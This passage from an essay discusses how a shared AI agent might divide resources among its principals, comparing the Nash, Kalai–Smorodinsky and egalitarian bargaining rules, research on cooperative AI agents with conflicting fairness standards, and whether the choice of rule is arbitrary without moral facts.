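Mira and Tom's numerical disagreement can shrink to zero, but they could still disagree about the procedure, because Van Damme's game gives Mira 29 minutes more than Chun's. They could bargain over which game to play, but they would need a fallback for that bargaining too.

Sákovics and a co-author avoid the regress by starting with a function that specifies, for every set of options, how a conflict over it would end. With one weak axiom, this gives a unique solution, which they call the "agreement in the shadow of conflict". If the function describes what would really happen, evidence can settle disputes about it. But if neither Mira nor Tom can leave the shared AI, someone must choose the function, and Mira and Tom could disagree about that too.

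The regress therefore ends only when both accept something without bargaining over it. That might be a prediction they both believe, or a procedure they adopted before they knew whom it would favour. They might also settle out of impatience, since 29 minutes of computing time doesn't justify a week of meetings. For two states dividing something far more valuable, the same 5% of the total could justify years of argument.

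### Agents trained on different standards

The problem is worse if each principal sends a separate agent and nobody has agreed on a rule beforehand. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested this with small learning agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). In their simplest game, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing.

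Choosing B together gives the largest sum, and choosing S together is best for the worse-off player. Tossing a shared coin to decide between B and S gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product. An agent trained to maximise the sum and one trained to reduce inequality can therefore each act reasonably by its own standard and both end up with nothing. The conflict disappears in a symmetric version with payoffs of 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, because every impartial standard recommends the coin toss.

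Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the pairs typically cooperated. In the asymmetric games, performance fell slightly when two agents had the same standard and sharply when they had different ones. In a coin-collecting game, some agents mistook the other's standard for cheating and punished moves the other had made in pursuit of an impartial goal.

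The researchers then gave each agent a list of acceptable standards. If an agent noticed its partner following another standard on its list, it chose again at random from the list instead of punishing. In the game with B and S, coordination now failed only when the two lists shared no standards.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If Tom's agent accepts either rule and Mira's accepts only Nash's, the agents will always use Nash's. Each principal therefore has a reason to let their agent accept several rules, to avoid a breakdown, and a reason to let it accept only their favourite.

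These experiments used simple agents that knew each other's payoffs. More recent language models can discuss their differences, but the negotiators that Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained in 2026 pursued a single shared standard, so they didn't face this problem. Later theoretical work examines what agents can achieve if their standards never converge.

### Refusing some unfair offers

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a way to cooperate without rewarding greed. Suppose you think the fair payoffs are 12 for each side, and the other agent thinks they are 11 for you and 13 for itself. If you accept the other agent's split, you give others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But you can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for the other agent, because 11 is less than the 12 it would have got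 under your standard. Both sides lose something, but much less than if they had refused to cooperate and got 8 each.

Yudkowsky later added a version that uses chance. Suppose Mira offers Tom the Nash division, while he considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky division fair. He accepts with a probability slightly below 0.618/0.667, or about 93%. Mira then expects slightly less than 0.618, so she would have done better to offer what Tom considers fair. Tom expects about 0.535, compared with nothing if he always refused. If Mira had a fallback, Tom would use her gains over it. Only the ratio of her gains matters, so he doesn't have to compare her utility with his.

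The policy works only under fairly strict conditions:

- Mira must know about it before she makes her offer, and believe that Tom will follow it.
- Tom must know roughly what each division is worth to her. Otherwise he can't calculate the probability.
- A refusal must really cost her the deal. If she could repeat the offer until he accepted, or get the same terms from someone else, refusing would not deter her.
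- Tom must choose his idea of fairness independently of hers. If he moved it whenever she asked for more, she would again profit from asking.

Stuart Armstrong suggested in a reply to the 2013 post that each side should get what the other considers fair for it. Mira would get 0.618, her utility under Tom's rule, and Tom would get 0.577, his utility under hers. Each person's standard determines only the other's payoff, so neither could gain by adopting a greedier standard, but neither would lose anything by being mean. One commenter pointed out that a slightly spiteful agent could assign the other side almost nothing. Yudkowsky's approach discourages this by slightly reducing the payoff of anyone who makes an unfair proposal.

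### What transparent agents can guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that agents can limit the damage from conflicting demands if they can verify each other's decision procedures, for example by reading their source code. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a forum post about the proof, describes two countries that dispute a territory worth 100. They can divide it in any way, but if their demands conflict, they fight a war in which each loses 50. The worst division for either country is to give up the whole territory, which is still better than the war.

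Each agent keeps the bargaining strategy it would have used anyway and adds a clause that applies if the result is bad. The clause lists other outcomes the agent would accept. If any outcomes appear on both lists, the agents carry out one that neither can improve on without hurting the other.

An agent can safely add outcomes that raise the other side's payoff no higher than what that side would get from its least-preferred efficient trade. The other side has no reason to bargain harder to get them, since it gains nothing beyond that level. If both agents add such outcomes, each gets at least as much as it would from its least-preferred efficient trade. This is a safe Pareto improvement, Oesterheld and Conitzer's term for a change that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would have been, whatever strategies they had planned to use.

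The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, that every commitment is fully credible, and that both agents know the payoffs and possible strategies. Each must also believe that the other won't punish it for adding the extra outcomes, and must add them even if it expects to gain nothing. Finally, the method for choosing from the overlap must never leave either agent worse off when options that are better for both are added.

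The theorem doesn't require the agents to agree on a bargaining solution, so its guarantee is weak. Mira's least-preferred efficient division gives Tom the whole night, and Tom's gives it to Mira. The theorem therefore guarantees them only (0, 0), the same as a breakdown. The guarantee helps when a breakdown is worse than giving in completely, as in the war. If Mira and Tom first limited the talks to divisions between their two rules, the guarantee would rise to 0.618 for her and 0.577 for him, the same payoffs as under Armstrong's proposal.

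No stronger guarantee is possible under these assumptions. A country that expects the other to give way to an aggressive demand may see no advantage in offering more than the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues' agents can therefore avoid the worst outcomes and still miss out on much of what they could have gained.

### The Nash solution as a focal point

Agents could avoid this waste if each expected the others to use the same rule. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a focal point for distant agents who can't communicate. It is simple, it follows from plausible axioms, and several models of actual bargaining lead to it. It was also the first solution that economists published, so other intelligent beings might find it first too. Treutlein searched the literature and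 found more than ten times as many papers for the Nash solution as for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but concedes that Nash's fame and early start may partly explain this.

Treutlein also prefers the Nash solution because, unlike the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it gives an aim more weight when several agents share it. But Mira gained from this extra weight when the AI counted her manager as a principal, so some agents may not see it as an advantage.

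One argument for the symmetric Nash solution comes from a bargaining game that Nash studied, in which both sides state demands at once and get them only if the demands are compatible. Many divisions are equilibria of this game, but Nash found that making it slightly uncertain which demands are compatible singles out the symmetric solution. Duman and Trockel show that a similar argument supports the asymmetric Nash solutions, and conclude that the symmetric one is special only because it is symmetric.

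To coordinate, distant agents that agreed on the product rule would also have to use the same fallback, the same list of principals and the same exponents. A different fallback can move Mira's Nash share much further than switching to Tom's rule would. People can also find more than one division obvious, as Roth and Murnighan's participants did with their lottery tickets.

AI developers could create a focal point more directly by publishing the rule, fallback and exponents their agents use. If everyone expected Nash's rule, Tom's agent would do better to accept 0.577 than to insist on 0.618 and risk getting nothing. Mira's agent would likewise do better to accept 0.618 than to hold out for more if everyone expected the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

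## Whether the choice is arbitrary if there are no moral facts

If a developer published a bargaining rule, Mira and Tom would each have a reason to follow it. But the developer would first have to choose the rule, and Tom might ask why it should be Nash's. If Mira replied that Nash's rule is fair, she would be making a moral claim, and some philosophers think no moral claim is true.

Their view is moral error theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares to atheism. An atheist accepts that "God loves you" is an attempt to state a fact, but thinks there is no God to make it true. An error theorist accepts that "stealing is wrong" is an attempt to state a fact, but thinks that nothing has the property of being morally wrong. On this view, it is untrue that the AI morally ought to divide the night fairly, and it is also untrue that giving Mira everything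 would be wrong.

In 1977, J. L. Mackie defended error theory partly by appealing to moral disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, he thought cultures disagree about matters such as monogamy because they live differently, and that this explains the disagreement better than some cultures being worse at perceiving moral facts. Disputes about bargaining rules often have a simpler explanation, since people favour the rule that gives them more. But economists with nothing at stake also disagree about independence of irrelevant alternatives and individual monotonicity, even though they accept the same theorems.

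Some philosophers who aren't error theorists also deny that there are objective moral facts. Noncognitivists such as A. J. Ayer think that calling theft wrong expresses disapproval and is neither true nor false. Non-objectivists think that moral facts exist but depend on people's attitudes, much as the price of a diamond does. If fairness depended on attitudes in this way, people's attitudes could make one bargaining rule the fair one. Error theorists can't appeal to such a fact, so the charge that their choice of rule is arbitrary seems strongest against them.

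### The charge

The argument for the charge has five premises:

1. The Pareto principle leaves many outcomes open.
2. An AI needs a rule to choose among them.
3. The available rules disagree.
4. Only a moral fact could make one rule a better choice than another.
5. There are no moral facts.

The first three are hard to deny. An AI that decided each case without a stated rule would still choose among Pareto-optimal outcomes, but less predictably. The rules can also disagree by much more than the 29 minutes in Mira and Tom's case.

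In a famous example from *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite, 1955), Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in adjoining flats and can hear each other play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives them the following utilities for an evening.

| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
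| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Under every efficient plan, they take turns, so they have to decide how many evenings each gets. If they fail to agree, both play at once, which is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, who dislikes silence even more.

If Luke plays on a fraction *x* of the evenings, he gains (1 + *x*)/2 over the fallback and Matthew gains (8 − 7*x*)/9. The Nash solution maximises the product of these gains, so Luke plays one evening in fourteen. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution he plays four in eleven. Braithwaite gave Luke 17 evenings to every 26 for Matthew, or about 40%. Braithwaite equalised the two men's gains after using a geometrical argument to find a common unit, which in effect made one unit of Matthew's utility in the table equal to 1.2 units of Luke's. If their units counted equally, Luke would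 get 30% of the evenings.

So the argument depends on its fourth premise, that only a moral fact could favour one of these rules. Whether that premise is true depends partly on what "arbitrary" means. A choice may be arbitrary because no fact settles it, because nobody could justify it to the person it disadvantages, or because it depends on something the parties consider irrelevant, such as the order of their names on a contract.

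Either complaint can hold without the other. No fact about roads settled whether a country should drive on the left or the right, but drivers have good reason to accept whichever side was chosen. A contract may settle exactly who gets to use the agent each night, and the person who loses out may still find its terms indefensible.

Error theorists must admit that no moral fact settles how Luke and Matthew should divide their evenings. But someone who doesn't believe in moral facts can still have a reason to choose a rule, for instance that it serves an aim both parties share. If such reasons can favour one rule over another, the fourth premise is false.

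### Axioms as requirements of fairness

Many people read Nash's axioms as requirements of fairness. If symmetry is a moral requirement, an error theorist has to reject it, as they reject all the others. Nash's theorem would still be true, but the error theorist would need a non-moral reason to adopt its axioms.

*Game Theory and Ethics* also compares the best-known rules on population monotonicity, which requires that when some people join or leave, the change does not make some of the others better off and the rest worse off. The Nash solution fails this test. Gauthier's rule, which is the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for two parties, passes it but fails the earlier test in which Priya takes her hours and leaves. Proportional solutions pass both tests, but they need a common utility scale, and many philosophers think that choosing one brings in moral judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia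 of Philosophy concludes that no rule is clearly best and that anyone who picks one is committed to certain normative judgements.

Those judgements needn't be moral. An error theorist can treat the axioms as the specification for a tool. If researchers can't check one another's utility scales, a scale-invariant rule avoids arguments about units. If users often come and go, the laboratory may want a rule under which a departure doesn't require renegotiating everyone else's shares. Ordinary facts like these about what would serve people's purposes can favour one rule over another.

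Purposes can also show that a feature is irrelevant. Neither Mira nor Tom cares which units the AI uses, so both have a reason to reject a rule whose answer changes with the units. But they disagree about whether her share should shrink when she can no longer use the last third of the night. They would need another shared purpose to settle that by specification.

### What rational people would agree to

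Another defence of a rule is that rational people would agree to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* explains that social contract theorists justify a principle by showing that the people who live under it would agree to it, each for their own reasons. The justification comes from the agreement, so it doesn't need an independent moral truth. Some of these theorists, known as contractarians, try to derive all moral reasons from non-moral ones. An error theorist could follow the resulting advice without calling it morality.

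*Morals by Agreement* (Gauthier, 1986), the most influential modern attempt, describes morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interests. People need such a constraint because of cases like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. People disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition can trust one another and avoid that outcome.

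Gauthier also says how the parties should divide the benefits. A party's relative concession is the fraction of their largest possible gain that they give up. Gauthier's principle is to make the largest relative concession as small as possible. If Luke plays four evenings in eleven, he and Matthew each concede 32%. The Nash solution requires Luke to concede 46% and Matthew only 6%, and Gauthier would expect a rational Luke to refuse it.

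This probably doesn't predict how rational people would bargain. Matthew can answer that Luke has more to lose if the talks fail, and the alternating-offers models support the Nash solution instead. Those models' predictions also depend on details of the procedure, such as the risk of breakdown, so a prediction about one procedure doesn't give people who use another a reason to accept the same split.

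Gauthier also limits the starting point. Under a version of John Locke's proviso on property, nobody may enter the bargain with an advantage they got by making others worse off. The argument for this is meant to be practical, since coerced people have little reason to keep an agreement. But the proviso is hard to apply to Luke and Matthew, because each spoils the other's music when both play. If it forbids either man from playing over the other, the fallback is silence, and Gauthier's principle gives Luke 44% of the evenings instead of 36%.

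The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes a dilemma for contractarian theories. If a theorist uses moral norms to make the starting point fair, those norms justify the outcome more than the agreement does. If the theorist sets no constraints, the outcome may only reflect who can threaten whom. John Thrasher argues that contractarians aren't entitled to assume that the parties are in symmetrical positions, while Johanna Thoma defends the assumption. Anita Superson points out that Gauthier's theory offers an answer to people who ask why they should be moral, but not to those who deny that any moral statement is true.

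By 2013 Gauthier had stopped treating the question as a bargaining problem. *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (Gauthier, 2013) examines simple interactions in which agents who maximise their own payoffs reach one outcome when another would be better for everyone. Gauthier concludes that rational agents should instead cooperate on an agreed Pareto-optimal outcome. In the revised theory, they choose the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible.

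Luke still gets four evenings in eleven, provided both men measure their gains from the evenings when both play. The new justification doesn't depend on how hard people would bargain. But giving Luke one evening in fourteen is also Pareto-optimal, so a wish to avoid waste gives Matthew no reason to prefer the larger share for Luke. To prefer it, he also has to care about proportionate gains, and an error theorist can't tell him that morality requires him to.

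### Fairness as a convention

In the two volumes of *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998), Ken Binmore, who helped connect alternating offers with the Nash solution, treats fairness as something that evolved. People who live together face many situations with several possible equilibria, and a shared norm of fairness lets them settle on one without fighting. Even the scale on which they compare one person's needs with another's comes from their culture. Binmore therefore uses a proportional solution without claiming that its scale is objectively correct, and argues that the solution matches Aristotle's account of distributive justice.

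An AI could apply this account by learning which standards its principals' community already uses. If everyone at the laboratory divides machine time by project rather than by person, Mira and Tom probably both expect the AI to do the same. The method works less well for two states with different traditions, since each could propose its own standard.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms has studied how an even split could become a convention. In his model, people meet in pairs and each claims a third, a half or two thirds of some good. They get what they claimed if the two claims add up to no more than the whole, and nothing otherwise. Each person always makes the same claim, and claims that do well become more common in the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* reports 10,000 runs with random starting populations, of which 62% ended with everyone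 claiming half.

A population can also get stuck with half its members claiming a third and half claiming two thirds. A quarter of meetings are then between two people who each claim two thirds, and both get nothing. The average payoff is a third of the good instead of a half. Populations are less likely to get stuck this way if people tend to meet others who make the same claim. In the encyclopedia's simulation, every population ended with an even split when people had a modest tendency of this kind.

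The model explains how equal shares could become customary without anyone perceiving a moral fact. But its members are interchangeable, whereas Mira and Tom value extra hours differently, so the model doesn't determine whether they should equalise hours, utility or something else. Explaining why a practice evolved also doesn't show that following it is rational for someone who could do better by breaking it.

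Still, a convention can give people a reason to comply. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm when they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Tom may therefore accept a customary rule even if he would have preferred another. But Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's work suggests that almost any norm can survive if enough people punish those who break it. So custom gives Tom a reason to follow a rule for now, but not a reason to oppose changing it.

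### Preferences about the procedure

Mira and Tom may also have preferences about how the AI makes decisions, and they may agree on those even when they want different results. Suppose they will share the agent for a hundred nights. Each night, one of them has work for which every hour is equally useful, and the other has work with diminishing returns. A coin toss decides who has which. Both think a whole night is equally valuable for either kind of work.

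Before the coin tosses, each wants the rule with the highest average utility over the two positions. Relative utilitarianism gives 75% of the night to the person with steady returns and yields an average of 0.625, compared with 0.622 under the Nash solution and 0.618 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so both would choose it. Nobody has to compare Mira's utility with Tom's, because each compares only two kinds of night in their own life. If both thought a whole night was twice as valuable for the work with diminishing returns, they would agree to give that work the entire night.

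This seems to be the best reply to the charge. The choice rests on aims that both people have, and each can explain it to the other on a night when the other loses. However, the reply works only if they really expect to change places, and Matthew already knows that he plays the trumpet and tolerates noise.

Some philosophers ask people to imagine that they don't know such things. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, wealth or place in it. Harsanyi had earlier used a similar idea to defend utilitarianism. Rawls instead defended the difference principle, which requires arranging income and wealth so that the least advantaged group does as well as possible. So imagining ignorance isn't enough to settle which rule to use.

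The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement. Imagining one may help people discover what they have reason to do, but Matthew can ask why he should care what he would have chosen if he had known less about himself. He has a reason to care if he wants to act impartially, but otherwise he can admit that he would have chosen differently behind the veil and still keep his evenings.

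Gerald Gaus adds that if the imagined parties resemble real people, they will agree that any of several contracts would be better than none but rank those contracts differently. Rawls reached a single answer by denying his parties most of the information that makes people disagree. Mira and Tom would both accept any rule between Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarianism if the alternative were no agent, but that shared preference may not be enough to choose one of those rules.

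### Objecting to a split won by threats

In 1971 Rawls used Luke and Matthew to argue that bargaining theory can't define justice. Principles of justice are meant to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning, so Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" could be one of them. In the example, Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the noise less. If he played the drums and didn't care whether Luke was playing, he would reject any agreement that gave Luke even one evening alone.

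Rawls thought Braithwaite's analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point. In later work, which Otsuka (2025) discusses in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls took an equal division of income and wealth as the benchmark for judging whether everyone in a society gains from cooperation. The table gives Luke's share of the evenings, to show how much the starting point matters for the two musicians. In the last column, their units of utility count equally.

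| If they fail to agree | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play every evening | 7% | 36% | 30% |
| Neither plays | 31% | 44% | 52% |
| A coin decides who plays each evening | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An error theorist can recommend any of these fallbacks but can't claim that justice requires it or that Matthew wrongs Luke by exploiting the noise. They can still say that Luke has good reason to dislike the result, and that a developer who also dislikes it has a reason not to build an AI that rewards threats.

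They can also point to the consequences. If tolerating noise gets a man more evenings, both men have a reason to pretend that noise doesn't bother them, and Luke has a reason to buy earplugs he would rather not wear. Like the unused workstations and the search for damaging complaints, these efforts produce nothing. People who don't yet know who will have the advantage may therefore all prefer an AI that ignores that advantage.

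Sometimes one side also has a reason to leave. Treutlein shows that when the fallback is a pair of threats, the Nash solution can give someone less than they would get if everyone pursued their own interests. That person would do better without the shared AI, unless the threats continue after they leave. If the fallback is extremely bad, however, people may accept almost anything to avoid it. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people would hand all power to a sovereign to escape a war of all against all, and companies or states that feared a catastrophic AI race might accept similarly lopsided terms.

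None of this will persuade Matthew if he has the advantage, expects to keep it and enjoys using it. A moral realist, who believes in objective moral facts, can tell him that he is acting wrongly, but an error theorist can't. That matters if Matthew wants to do what is right. If he doesn't, the realist and the error theorist must both rely on his other aims or on rules that other people enforce.

### People and animals with no power to refuse

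People with a threat advantage can at least take part in the bargain. A purely self-interested group has no reason to share with anyone who can neither add to what the group produces nor disrupt it. *Contractarianism* notes that this may exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Philosophers including Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum find that unacceptable. Young children and future people are in a similar position, since they can't bargain for themselves.

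The exclusion comes from the reason for using a bargaining rule, not from the rule's formula. Suppose the laboratory keeps mice, and the agent could spend part of the night monitoring and improving conditions in their cages. The mice can't refuse an agreement, so if Mira and Tom are self-interested, their bargain gives the mice nothing. But if the laboratory lists the mice as a third principal for whom every hour is equally valuable, the Nash solution gives 40% of the night to the mice, 40% to Mira and 20% to Tom.

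Listing the mice as parties changes the outcome far more than switching between rules would. Somebody must also estimate their utilities, decide whether the colony counts once or each mouse counts separately, and choose what happens to them if the talks fail. Nash's axioms don't determine any of these. Someone who defends the rule as a way to treat all affected parties impartially has a reason to list the mice, but someone who defends it as a prediction of rational agreement has none.

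Powerless people and animals can benefit if a principal cares about them. If Mira wants to give some of her hours to the mice, the AI can respect that wish, but the hours come out of her share. Caring about the other principal can reduce her share even more. Suppose Mira cares half as much about Tom's utility as about her own, so that her utility is *x* + ½√(1 − *x*). The Nash solution then reduces her share of the night from 67% to 41%, although she would still prefer to keep 94%. Because she now also values Tom's hours, the product of their utilities is largest when he gets more of them.

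Susan Dimock warns that bargains can exploit people's concern for others in this way, especially the concern of women, whom many societies train to put others first. Gauthier avoids the problem by leaving such concern out of the bargain. But Donald Hubin objects that people who care about others may then have no reason to keep an agreement designed for people who don't. An AI would need a policy on which of these preferences to count, and the principals might disagree about that too.

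Self-interested principals have some reason to protect people who lack power now. Any of them may become seriously disabled, so they have a reason to want an AI that would still serve them if that happened. Today's children will also be able to contest the AI's decisions within a few years. These reasons don't extend to animals, and they apply only weakly to people who will live centuries from now. Rawls tried to include future people by supposing that the parties don't know which generation they belong to, but people who do know will find that convincing only if they care about later generations.

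Charles Mills and Carole Pateman reinterpret the social contract as a series of historical agreements by which some people maintained white supremacy and male dominance. Those agreements could benefit everyone who made them while harming the people they excluded. An AI that is Pareto-optimal for its principals could likewise harm everyone else. An error theorist can't say that the excluded are morally entitled to be principals. But a developer who cares what happens to them can include them, and people who fear being left out can campaign for laws that require it.

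### Moral realists need a rule too

Believing in moral facts doesn't remove the choice. The facts might require an AI to show its principals equal concern without determining whether that means equal gains, equal fractions of their largest possible gains, or equal exponents in the product of their gains. If so, a realist would have to choose among the permitted rules for some other reason, just as an error theorist does.

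Even if moral facts did single out one rule, realists might not know which. *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that if moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, everybody could be wrong about them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the Nash solution is the just one and a 30% chance for each of two egalitarian solutions that measure utility differently. If the developer follows the most probable view, they will choose the Nash solution. But if the two egalitarian solutions count as versions of one view, that view is the most probable, at 60%.

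Following the most probable theory gives results that depend on how one divides up the theories, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count as a serious problem. They also criticise the method for ignoring how much is at stake according to each theory. The bargain among theories that they examine avoids the first problem, because splitting a theory in two doesn't change the result. But the developer would then need a bargaining rule to decide which bargaining rule is just, as well as a fallback that no fact settles. Choosing the Nash solution for this because it is just would assume the answer, so the developer would need another reason to choose it.
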